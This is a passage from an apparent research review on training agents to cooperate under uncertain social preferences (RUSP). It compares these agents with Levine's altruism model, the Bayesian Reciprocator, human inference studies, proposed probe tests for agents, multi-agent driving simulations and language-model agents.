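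The test does count against the idea that agents literally estimate how much a co-player cares about them. The agent's inputs already show that its co-player puts no weight on its reward, and watching the co-player's moves can't improve on that. Yet the agent still treats a cooperator better than a defector. Agents in soft teams could also learn to reciprocate without noise, when they had no need to infer the weights. If these agents infer anything, it must be how the co-player will respond to them, not how much it cares. The learners of Weis and colleagues seem to do something similar, since they stopped cooperating when given a description of each co-player in advance.

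Results from Hold Out give some support to the idea that agents infer who cares about them. Only agents trained with noisy views treated a co-player as it had treated others. An agent that merely repeats what a co-player last did to it could not do this, because the co-player had not yet done anything to it. But a slightly broader rule, like copying whatever the agent last saw the co-player do to anyone, would produce the same behavior. RUSP agents may follow a rule with co-players they have met and use inference for those they have only watched.

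### Levine's model of altruism and spite

Economists have written this kind of inference into models of human behavior. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) gave each player a hidden coefficient of altruism, a, between −1 and 1, where a negative value means spite. Player i maximizes its own payoff plus a weighted sum of the other players' payoffs, and its weight on player j is

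(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ).

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a player's generosity depends on the other player's. At λ = 0, each player gives everybody the same fixed weight. Above 0, players care more about people they believe to be altruistic, so every move also reveals information that changes how others will treat the player who made it.

Levine estimated these numbers from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. With λ at 0.45, the weights are:

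| Player's type and share of the population | Toward a spiteful player | Toward a normal player | Toward an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful, a = −0.90 (20%) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| Normal, a = −0.22 (52%) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Altruistic, a = 0.29 (28%) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Fixed weights could not explain the data. About 65% of people accepted demands of around $7, which in Levine's model means that normal players were indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Accepting gives them $3 and the other player $7, so their weight on that player must be −3/7, or about −0.43. If normal players put this weight on everyone, demanding $7 would be worth 3.71 to them, allowing for rejections, and demanding $6 only 3.43. But they demanded $6. With λ above 0, a demand of $7 marks the proposer as spiteful, so a normal player can reject it without putting such a negative weight on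 everyone.

The same numbers did well in a second game, in which two players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing, though Levine had used the last move of that game to set the altruists' coefficient. People lost about 1.5 cents per game by departing from the choices the model predicted were best, compared with 14.5 cents under a model of purely selfish players. The model fitted a game in which people contribute to a common pool less well, because it predicts that people will give everything or nothing, and most contributors gave only part of what they had.

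RUSP has no counterpart to λ. An agent can learn what its weights are during an episode, but they stay the same whatever it finds out about its co-player.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, made a player's concern for others depend entirely on inference. Their Bayesian Reciprocator is a program with fixed equations, not a trained network. It values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff, multiplied by its belief that this player is a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

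Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ).

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the payoffs, the sum runs over all the other players, and Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ) is player i's belief, between 0 and 1, that player j has the same utility function. After each move by j, Bayes' rule updates the belief in every possible type:

new belief in a type ∝ (chance that this type would make the move, given the game and j's beliefs about i) × old belief in the type.

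The move that the type would prefer has a high probability, and any other move, which can happen only by mistake, has a low one. The program initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the other player being of its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types.

Suppose the alternatives are a selfish type and an altruist that values everyone's payoff equally. Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other 3, and each does the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives if its belief exceeds 1/3, the cost divided by the benefit.

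If Alice moves first and keeps, she is probably selfish. A reciprocator would start with a belief of 0.5 and intend to give, as would an altruist, so either would keep only by mistake. Bob's belief that she is selfish rises from 25% to

0.25 × 0.95 / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 86%.

Now suppose Bob had moved first and kept. By the same calculation, a reciprocator in Alice's place would think that Bob had only a 9% chance of being one and would intend to keep. Her refusal is what both a selfish player and a reciprocator would do, so the chance that she is selfish rises only to

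0.25 × 0.95 / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 33%.

These are Bob's beliefs in all four cases, together with what he expects to gain from giving if he is a reciprocator:

| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist | Bob's expected gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Keeps unprovoked | 9% | 86% | 5% | −0.73 |
| Keeps after Bob kept | 66% | 33% | 2% | 0.97 |
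| Gives unprovoked | 66% | 2% | 33% | 0.97 |
| Gives after Bob kept | 9% | 5% | 86% | −0.73 |

If Bob had kept by mistake, he would now give. Alice would then return to her original 50% belief in him and give as well. Two tit-for-tat players would go on keeping after such a mistake until another mistake interrupted them.

The last row shows how this differs from Levine's model, in which everyone is kindest to altruists. The Bayesian Reciprocator values only its own type, so it takes advantage of an unconditional altruist once it recognizes one.

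Bob has to know what Alice believed about him to judge her refusal, and that depends on what she thought he believed about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by giving each pair of players one shared set of beliefs, the beliefs an outsider would hold after seeing everything both players saw.

### Where it wins and where it fails

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the program in simulated evolution. In most of their experiments, ten players of different types collected payoffs and occasionally copied the type of someone who had done well. Each game had two or three players and a random number of options, with random costs and benefits, so no decision came up twice. Tit-for-tat can't play such games because no option is labeled "cooperate".

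Against selfish and altruistic players, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type in these conditions:

| Setting | Bayesian Reciprocator most common | Selfish type most common |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, 2.5% mistakes | Three rounds or more | Fewer than three rounds |
| Nine rounds | Mistakes in fewer than 30% of moves | More mistakes than that |
| Pairs meet only once, all moves public | Mistakes in more than 20% of moves tolerated | Players misperceive 7.5% of moves or more |

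A mistaken move causes less trouble than a misperceived one because all players see the same mistake. When players see different things, each still assumes the others saw what it saw, so it may interpret a justified refusal as unprovoked.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against strategies including always-defect, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that extorts its co-player. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, win-stay lose-shift did best when players moved simultaneously, but only in long games with few mistakes. Always-defect took over in most other conditions. Adding the Bayesian Reciprocator let cooperation survive in shorter games, with lower benefits from cooperating and with more mistakes. The simple strategies failed once mistakes exceeded 10% of moves, while the Bayesian Reciprocator worked at two to three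 times that rate. Always-defect still won when games were very short, mistakes were very frequent or the benefits of cooperation were very low.

Two features of the experiments make the inference easier than it would be elsewhere. The Bayesian Reciprocator's list of possible types included the rivals it faced, and the selfish type considered only its payoff from the current move, so it never cooperated in order to seem cooperative. A selfish player that plans ahead could probably deceive a Bayesian Reciprocator, just as the selfish player in the model of Kreps and colleagues imitates a tit-for-tat player until near the end of the game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say instead that no one can imitate a Bayesian Reciprocator's behavior without becoming one. Learning agents that collect reward over a whole episode plan ahead in this sense.

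### How people infer what others care about

People come close to the ideal inference in simple settings. In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) showed participants two decisions in which a partner either took some money or let the participant have a different amount. Participants then predicted five more of the partner's decisions. The researchers compared these predictions with those of an ideal observer, a program that uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much weight the partner gives to the participant's payoff.

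They designed the decisions so that adding up gains and losses would not help. Here are four of the ten partners:

| Partner | First decision | Second decision | Weight inferred by the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives $29 instead of taking $29 | Gives $96 instead of losing $15 | 1.53 |
| E | Gives $35 instead of taking $5 | Gives $90 instead of taking $9 | 1.04 |
| F | Takes $50 instead of giving $29 | Takes $10 instead of giving $6 | 0.36 |
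| J | Takes $1 instead of giving $35 | Takes $59 instead of giving nothing | −0.49 |

Partners A and E each gave the participant $125 at a cost of $14 to themselves, while F and J each took $60, which cost the participant $35. A participant who counted only these totals, or only the number of generous choices, would make the same predictions for A as for E, and for F as for J. Instead, participants' average predictions correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.978 in an online sample of 63 and at 0.988 among 67 students. Participants were also angrier at J than at F, although both had cost them the same amount. They knew that a computer had generated the partners, and no real money was at stake, so the experiment measures how well people can make these inferences more than how they act on them.

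Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested a simple rule more directly. In their first experiment, 83 people repeatedly predicted the choices of four computer characters, each with fixed preferences, such as a selfish one and a competitive one. The researchers then scored different models by how badly they fitted people's predictions:

| Model of how people predict | Misfit (lower is better) |
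|---|---|
| Updates graded beliefs about the character's preferences | 5,811 |
| Best model with only a few types of character | about 8,470 |
| Never updates its starting beliefs | 10,684 |
| Uses only the character's last choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |

A rule based on the last choice did little better than guessing. Stanley and colleagues note that other ways of combining memory with new evidence might fit as well as Bayes' rule. They also tested more than 15,000 models that used a few fixed types, and none fit nearly as well as the graded model. This suggests that the Bayesian Reciprocator's short list of types is too coarse to describe people.

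In a second experiment, 73 people played one another. Most put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Levine, by contrast, estimated that 72% of people are spiteful to some degree. An important difference between the games is that Levine's responders were reacting to someone's demand, while the choosers here faced a passive recipient.

People also use information that RUSP agents never receive. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) found that observers learn about someone's social preferences from how long they take to decide, since a quick decision suggests a strong preference.

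### Tests for trained agents

Researchers could run similar tests on RUSP agents. In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs never changed and the agents couldn't see them, so a test with new payoffs requires agents trained on payoffs that they can see and that vary from round to round. The useful rounds are those in which cooperating also benefits the cooperator. Every RUSP agent cooperates in those rounds, whatever its weights, so its cooperation doesn't show whether it cares about its partner.

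If the co-player considers only the current round and the agent's own view of the weights is too noisy to use, the agent should cooperate after the co-player cooperates at a loss to itself. When cooperating also benefited the co-player, the chance that the two share a group is still 50%, and the agent loses 0.5 on average by cooperating in the next ordinary round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in both cases.

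Accidental defections can help test whether an agent uses a co-player's whole history. In the Alice and Bob example, if Alice refuses to give on her first move, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator falls to 9% and he stops giving. If they have already exchanged gifts once, the same refusal brings his belief back to 50% and he keeps giving. An agent that estimates motives should forgive a single defection more readily after a longer record of cooperation, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates regardless of the record. But a rule that cooperates with anyone who has mostly cooperated recently could also pass this test, so passing it wouldn't be enough to show that an agent estimates motives.

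To check whether the agent recognizes a justified refusal, the tester could force it to defect once and have the co-player retaliate once. Tit-for-tat answers the retaliation with another defection, but an agent that understands why the co-player retaliated shouldn't hold it against them. In a three-player version, the agent would watch one co-player refuse to cooperate with a known defector and another refuse to cooperate with a known cooperator, and then play both. An agent that only counts defections would treat the two co-players alike.

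Such tests must separate an agent's response to its co-player from its tendency to repeat itself. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five language models were all influenced more by their own last move than by their partner's. Suppose an agent cooperates with these probabilities:

| Agent's last move | Co-player cooperated | Co-player defected |
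|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 90% | 70% |
| Defected | 40% | 20% |

The co-player's last move changes the agent's probability of cooperating by 20 percentage points, and the agent's own last move changes it by 50. In the long run, this agent defects in 60% of rounds against always-defect and 20% against always-cooperate, a difference of 40 points. Baker's reciprocity score would therefore make the effect of the co-player's last move look twice as large as it is. Reporting the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round separates the effects of the two players' moves.

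Another test, which needs no new training, is to show an agent the same moves by the same co-player while changing only the noise level in its inputs. An agent that estimates the weights should rely more on the moves when its inputs are noisier, since it has more to learn from them. An agent that follows a rule about moves would not change its behavior.

Reading the agents' memory would complement these tests. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this for a cooperative cooking game in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. A recurrent agent worked with partners that differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup, and it could tell its partner which job to do. The researchers then trained linear probes (simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity) to estimate each partner's speed from the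 agent's memory.

The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent watched its partner. They were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners. When agents couldn't influence their partners' actions, their memory contained much less about the partners' speed, even less than the memory of agents trained with only one partner. This suggests looking for estimates of the weights in RUSP agents in situations where knowing the weights would affect the agents' decisions.

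For RUSP agents, a probe would use the agent's activations to predict the co-player's true weight on the agent's reward, in episodes where the agent's view of that weight is noisy. It should do better than a formula that uses only the noisy view and the last moves, because otherwise it may have found only a copy of the inputs. The probe should also work for a co-player the agent has watched but not played with.

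Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the estimate drives the agent's behavior. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents with built-in inference about their partners. Those that put little weight on a partner's payoff mostly refused to cooperate, even after learning that the partner was cooperative. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest transplanting an agent's memory from one episode into another, which could test whether the estimate matters. The tester would give an agent about to face a stranger the memory of an agent that had met either a generous or a selfish co-player, and make the last-move inputs identical in both cases. If the agent cooperated more with the memory from the generous co-player, something in its memory would be guiding its choice. To show that this was the estimate, the tester would have to change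 only the part of the memory that the probe reads.

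## What limits the approach outside small simulated games?

RUSP and SVO training both need a program that sees every agent's reward and gives each agent a share of the others' rewards. This is easy when one researcher runs all the agents. But two carmakers whose cars meet at a junction would have to disclose their reward signals to each other, and neither has a reason to.

### Training without other agents' rewards

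*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes part of this requirement. During training, its agents see one another's observations and actions but only their own rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies this model to another agent's experience to estimate the reward it would have earned in that agent's place. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can estimate what an apple is worth to another agent.

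The estimates replace the true rewards in a standard social preference. The researchers tried SVO, a benevolent preference that adds the others' average outcome to the agent's own, and inequity aversion. They used the estimates either in the agent's reward or in the learning update, where the estimates change how strongly training reinforces each action.

In the five-agent version of Escape Room, one of the three test games, three agents must pull a lever at the same moment. Each of them loses 1 point, and any agent at the door then earns 10, so the group can earn at most 2 × 10 − 3 = 17 points. Selfish agents earned about zero, while the best agents with estimated rewards earned 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. However, the same agents pulled the lever and lost points in every episode.

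The other two games were versions of Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven:

| Game | Preference | Others' rewards | Group's return | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Selfish | Not used | 248 | 5 |
| Cleanup | Benevolent | True | 1,530 | 0 |
| Cleanup | Benevolent | Estimated | 1,286 | 83 |
| Cleanup | Inequity-averse | True | 964 | 96 |
| Cleanup | Inequity-averse | Estimated | 1,353 | 252 |
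| Harvest | Selfish | Not used | 211 | 28 |
| Harvest | Benevolent | True | 657 | 1 |
| Harvest | Benevolent | Estimated | 416 | 9 |
| Harvest | SVO | True | 744 | 3 |
| Harvest | SVO | Estimated | 280 | 4 |

In Cleanup, the estimates were good enough to sustain cooperation, but it is less clear that they were better than true rewards. This is because the inequity-averse agents with estimates also gave one another credit for apples they could expect to eat later, which roughly doubled the group's return, while the agents with true rewards did not. The result for benevolent agents also depended on how the estimates were used. The agents in the table used them in the learning update. When the researchers put the same estimates into the reward instead, the group earned 1,512 and its poorest agent earned nothing.

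The method fell short in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues blame the reward model, because it relied on image features that the policy had learned for other purposes and the 50-point fines dominated it. Higher production also did not mean a better outcome for everyone. Among the benevolent agents with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the group's 657 points.

The look-ahead also stopped working when agents could see only the area around them. Inequity-averse agents without memory then earned nothing in Cleanup, although their reward estimates remained accurate. The method depends on agents being rewarded for similar things. The agents still cooperated when two of the five valued apples twice as much as the others did, but an agent can't use its own experience to estimate others' rewards from events that never reward it.

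RUSP would need still more disclosure, because designers would have to reveal a noisy version of their agents' weights to the other agents. It also needs one program to draw the groups and weights for all the agents. The selfish learners of Weis and colleagues avoid these problems because they need only their own rewards and a varied set of co-players.

### Uncertainty about the game

Uncertainty about payoffs can hinder cooperation, even though uncertainty about motives helped Baker's agents cooperate. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) paired selfish agents who could each invest 4 coins or keep them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and splits the result evenly. Each invested coin returns f/2 coins to its owner, so a selfish player should invest only if f is above 2, but the pair gains whenever f is above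 1.

The researchers drew f between 0.5 and 3.5. In the uncertain version, each agent saw f with a random error whose standard deviation was 2. An error that large hides most of the information: a reading of 3.5 should raise an agent's estimate of f only from 2 to about 2.3. Even so, a selfish agent that judges each reading separately does best to invest whenever the reading is above 2. The fourth column gives how often that rule would lead it to invest:

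| True f | Invests, exact view | Invests, noisy view | Best use of the noisy view | Noisy view plus imagined self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% | 78% |

The agents invested about half as often as they should have, even at 3.5, where investing is best for each player and for the pair. The drop at 1.5 is harder to interpret because selfish agents should not invest there, and Orzan and colleagues suspect the 78% came from training on many games in which investing is worthwhile.

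Two remedies helped. One gave each agent a public label, good or bad, which stayed good if the agent cooperated with good agents and refused to cooperate with bad ones. This raised investment under noise to 33% at f = 1.5 and 65% at f = 3.5. The other, shown in the last column, based 90% of an agent's reward on what it would earn against a copy of itself. It also made agents invest more at f = 0.5, where investing leaves both players worse off.

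Two differences from RUSP probably explain why noise hurt here. Orzan's agents saw only their noisy reading, plus the co-player's label in some versions, so they could not learn from a co-player's moves. They also all had the same noise level, as in one of Baker's less successful versions, so none was well enough informed to be worth following. Giving them memory and unequal noise would test this explanation. Outside a simulation, an agent may well be unsure of both the payoffs and its partner's motives, but Baker's experiments varied only the motives.

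### Generosity and fairness

RUSP's weights make an agent care about totals, not about how evenly agents share them. If an agent gives equal weight to itself and a co-player, it gets the same training reward whether they split 10 points evenly or one takes everything. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared in July 2026 but carries a 2022 conference reference, replaces the weighted sum with

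(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where α is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ sets its taste for equality. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values penalize unequal splits. With α at one half, 10 points are worth:

| Split | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 and 2 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The researchers trained pairs of agents in the harder Cleanup, where the cleaning beam often fails. With a combined preference of α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs. When agents instead shared rewards equally, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. Pairs with the combined preference spent about as much of their time cleaning as pairs that shared equally (30% and 28%), but earned 0.31 points per step compared with 0.18.

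Varying one setting at a time separated the effects of altruism and fairness. Lowering α, which makes agents more altruistic, increased the total amount of cleaning. Lowering ρ left the total unchanged but spread the work and the apples more evenly. Extreme altruism brought inequality back, as it did among the pure altruists in HarvestPatch. In Harvest, altruism prevented overharvesting, while fairness made little difference because even selfish agents earned nearly equal amounts.

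These results come mostly from two agents with identical preferences, and the researchers had to search for the best settings in each game. Their agents also tended not to punish free riders. Since the agents played only with each other, the even division of work doesn't show that either would stop cleaning for a partner that never cleaned.

### Credit in larger groups

An agent can learn from a shared reward only if it can tell which of its actions affected that reward. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained groups of 10 to 40 simulated cars on five road layouts. When every car's reward was the average over all cars, no car reached its destination on any layout. With 40 cars, a point earned by one car raises the average by only 0.025, and variation in the other cars' rewards easily hides that change.

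RUSP's groups would limit this problem, because agents outside a group have no weight. But as the number of agents grows, random partitions less often leave an agent alone in its group, and so completely selfish. The chance of this for a given agent falls from 50% with two agents to 23% with ten and 12% with 40. All agents are selfish in half of two-player episodes, 1 in 42 ten-player episodes and 1 in 37,338 episodes with 40 players. With many agents, training would therefore rarely give them practice at dealing with selfish co-players unless designers drew the groups differently. With 40 agents, each would also need 1,600 noisy weights and 1,600 noise levels as inputs.

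Training takes a lot of computation even in small groups; three agents in Oasis needed millions of episodes. Estimating others' rewards adds computation that grows with the square of the group size, because each agent must evaluate every other agent's experience. When Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents used these estimates in the learning update, they reached 93% of the optimum in Escape Room with five agents and 0% with twelve.

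### Cars with varied preferences

Researchers had introduced SVO to robotics in 2019 as a way to predict how people drive, according to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024). Peng and colleagues used it to train whole populations of cars. Each car trains on the same weighted sum as the agents of Madhushani and colleagues, except that the average covers only nearby cars. The cars draw their angles from a normal distribution, and training adjusts its mean and spread to improve the results of all cars together. These are the shares of cars that reached their destinations:

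| Road layout | Selfish | Neighbors' reward | Fixed draw near 0° | Learned draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 71% | 66% | 62% | 74% |
| Intersection | 60% | 67% | 70% | 79% |
| Tollgate | 83% | 57% | 60% | 86% |
| Bottleneck | 72% | 72% | 71% | 80% |
| Parking lot | 61% | 6% | 59% | 65% |

Drawing social preferences from a learned distribution helped most at the intersection, where selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked it. At the roundabout, the learned distribution's lead was smaller than the usual difference between training runs. The fixed distribution was narrow and centered on selfishness, so its poor results are not evidence against the wide randomization that RUSP uses.

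A preliminary experiment came closer to RUSP by giving each car a random preference angle between 0° and 90° in every episode. Each car received its angle as an input, so unlike RUSP agents, it knew its own preferences exactly. When the researchers then gave all cars the same angle, success was highest at one particular value. The trained populations yielded, queued and even reversed to make room, but nobody tested whether cars were more considerate toward cars that had been considerate themselves. Drivers also rarely meet again, so there are few opportunities for direct reciprocity on a road.

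*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that weighting another car's entire reward, as SVO does, is unrealistic because a driver can't see where that car is going. It instead treats a driver's concern for itself and its concern for others separately, because a single angle can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about either, from a selfish one. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (2023) replaces the central coordination that Peng and colleagues needed with communication between cars.

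*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) describes a simulation of a real road network with 111 travelers, 10 of them in automated cars that chose among three routes. When the cars' rewards included their effect on others' travel times, the average trip became shorter across all travelers, and six of the ten cars also shortened their own trips. The owners of the other four would have less reason to want a car with these rewards.

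Designers also have to choose the reward weights carefully. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that small changes in these weights can produce qualitatively different behavior. It also warns that cars trained only with one another may settle on driving habits that no human has.

### How people judge prosocial agents

People may refuse to deal with an agent they dislike, however well it performs. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play Coins with trained agents. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their color. Some agents had an SVO of 0° and others 45°. Half of each kind acted at random half the time, which made them less competent.

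People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones. In the first two studies, 200 people compared agents after playing with them and preferred the prosocial ones. In the third, 301 people each played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with it or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence explained 24% of the variation in these choices, and the person's score explained 10%. Each additional point of warmth on the five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent again, while competence made no significant difference.

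Some participants exploited the prosocial agents and felt guilty about it. One wrote that an agent had been "too nice" and that they had tried not to take many of its points. Others were angry at the selfish agents. Guilt may give a naive cooperator some protection, but little against someone who doesn't feel guilty.

The agents had trained only with copies of themselves, and none was a deliberate reciprocator, so we don't know how people would judge an agent that stops cooperating after they exploit it. They might find it fair, or as hostile as the selfish agents, especially if it retaliated for what they considered a mistake.

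### Language-model agents

As of December 2026, no published work appears to train language-model agents with randomly varied or hidden weights on other agents' rewards. The closest studies fix the preference in advance. In a method by Tennant and others (2025), described in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), a model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma and trains on its payoff plus a moral score for its moves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports on two versions of GPT-4o, one purely self-interested and one that weighs self-interest and moral concerns equally. The researchers calculated the best moves for each type and fine-tuned the model to copy them. They also fixed each type's beliefs about other players, so the training gave the model no reason to learn from a partner's behavior.

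Other studies vary preferences without training them. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) conditions models on different SVOs so that, as a group, they better match the variety of human choices. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) sets agents' initial parameters to create altruistic, selfish and mixed groups, then compares them. Altruistic groups lasted longest when resources were scarce, and mixed groups did better when resources were plentiful.

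Training can also make language models cooperate without any social preference. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made their models greedy. They then used Advantage Alignment, which takes into account how a co-player learns. It produced higher joint payoffs in all three of their dilemmas, including one that requires the players to talk, and the models resisted exploitation by greedy agents. Nobody has compared this method with RUSP on language models.

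A designer could try RUSP on a language model by writing noisy weights into its prompt, but language models, unlike Baker's untrained networks, already have social tendencies. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models split into egoistic and altruistic types in a social dilemma, and that the split persisted across prompts. Training would have to make the weights in the prompt override these tendencies before a model could learn anything from uncertainty about the weights.
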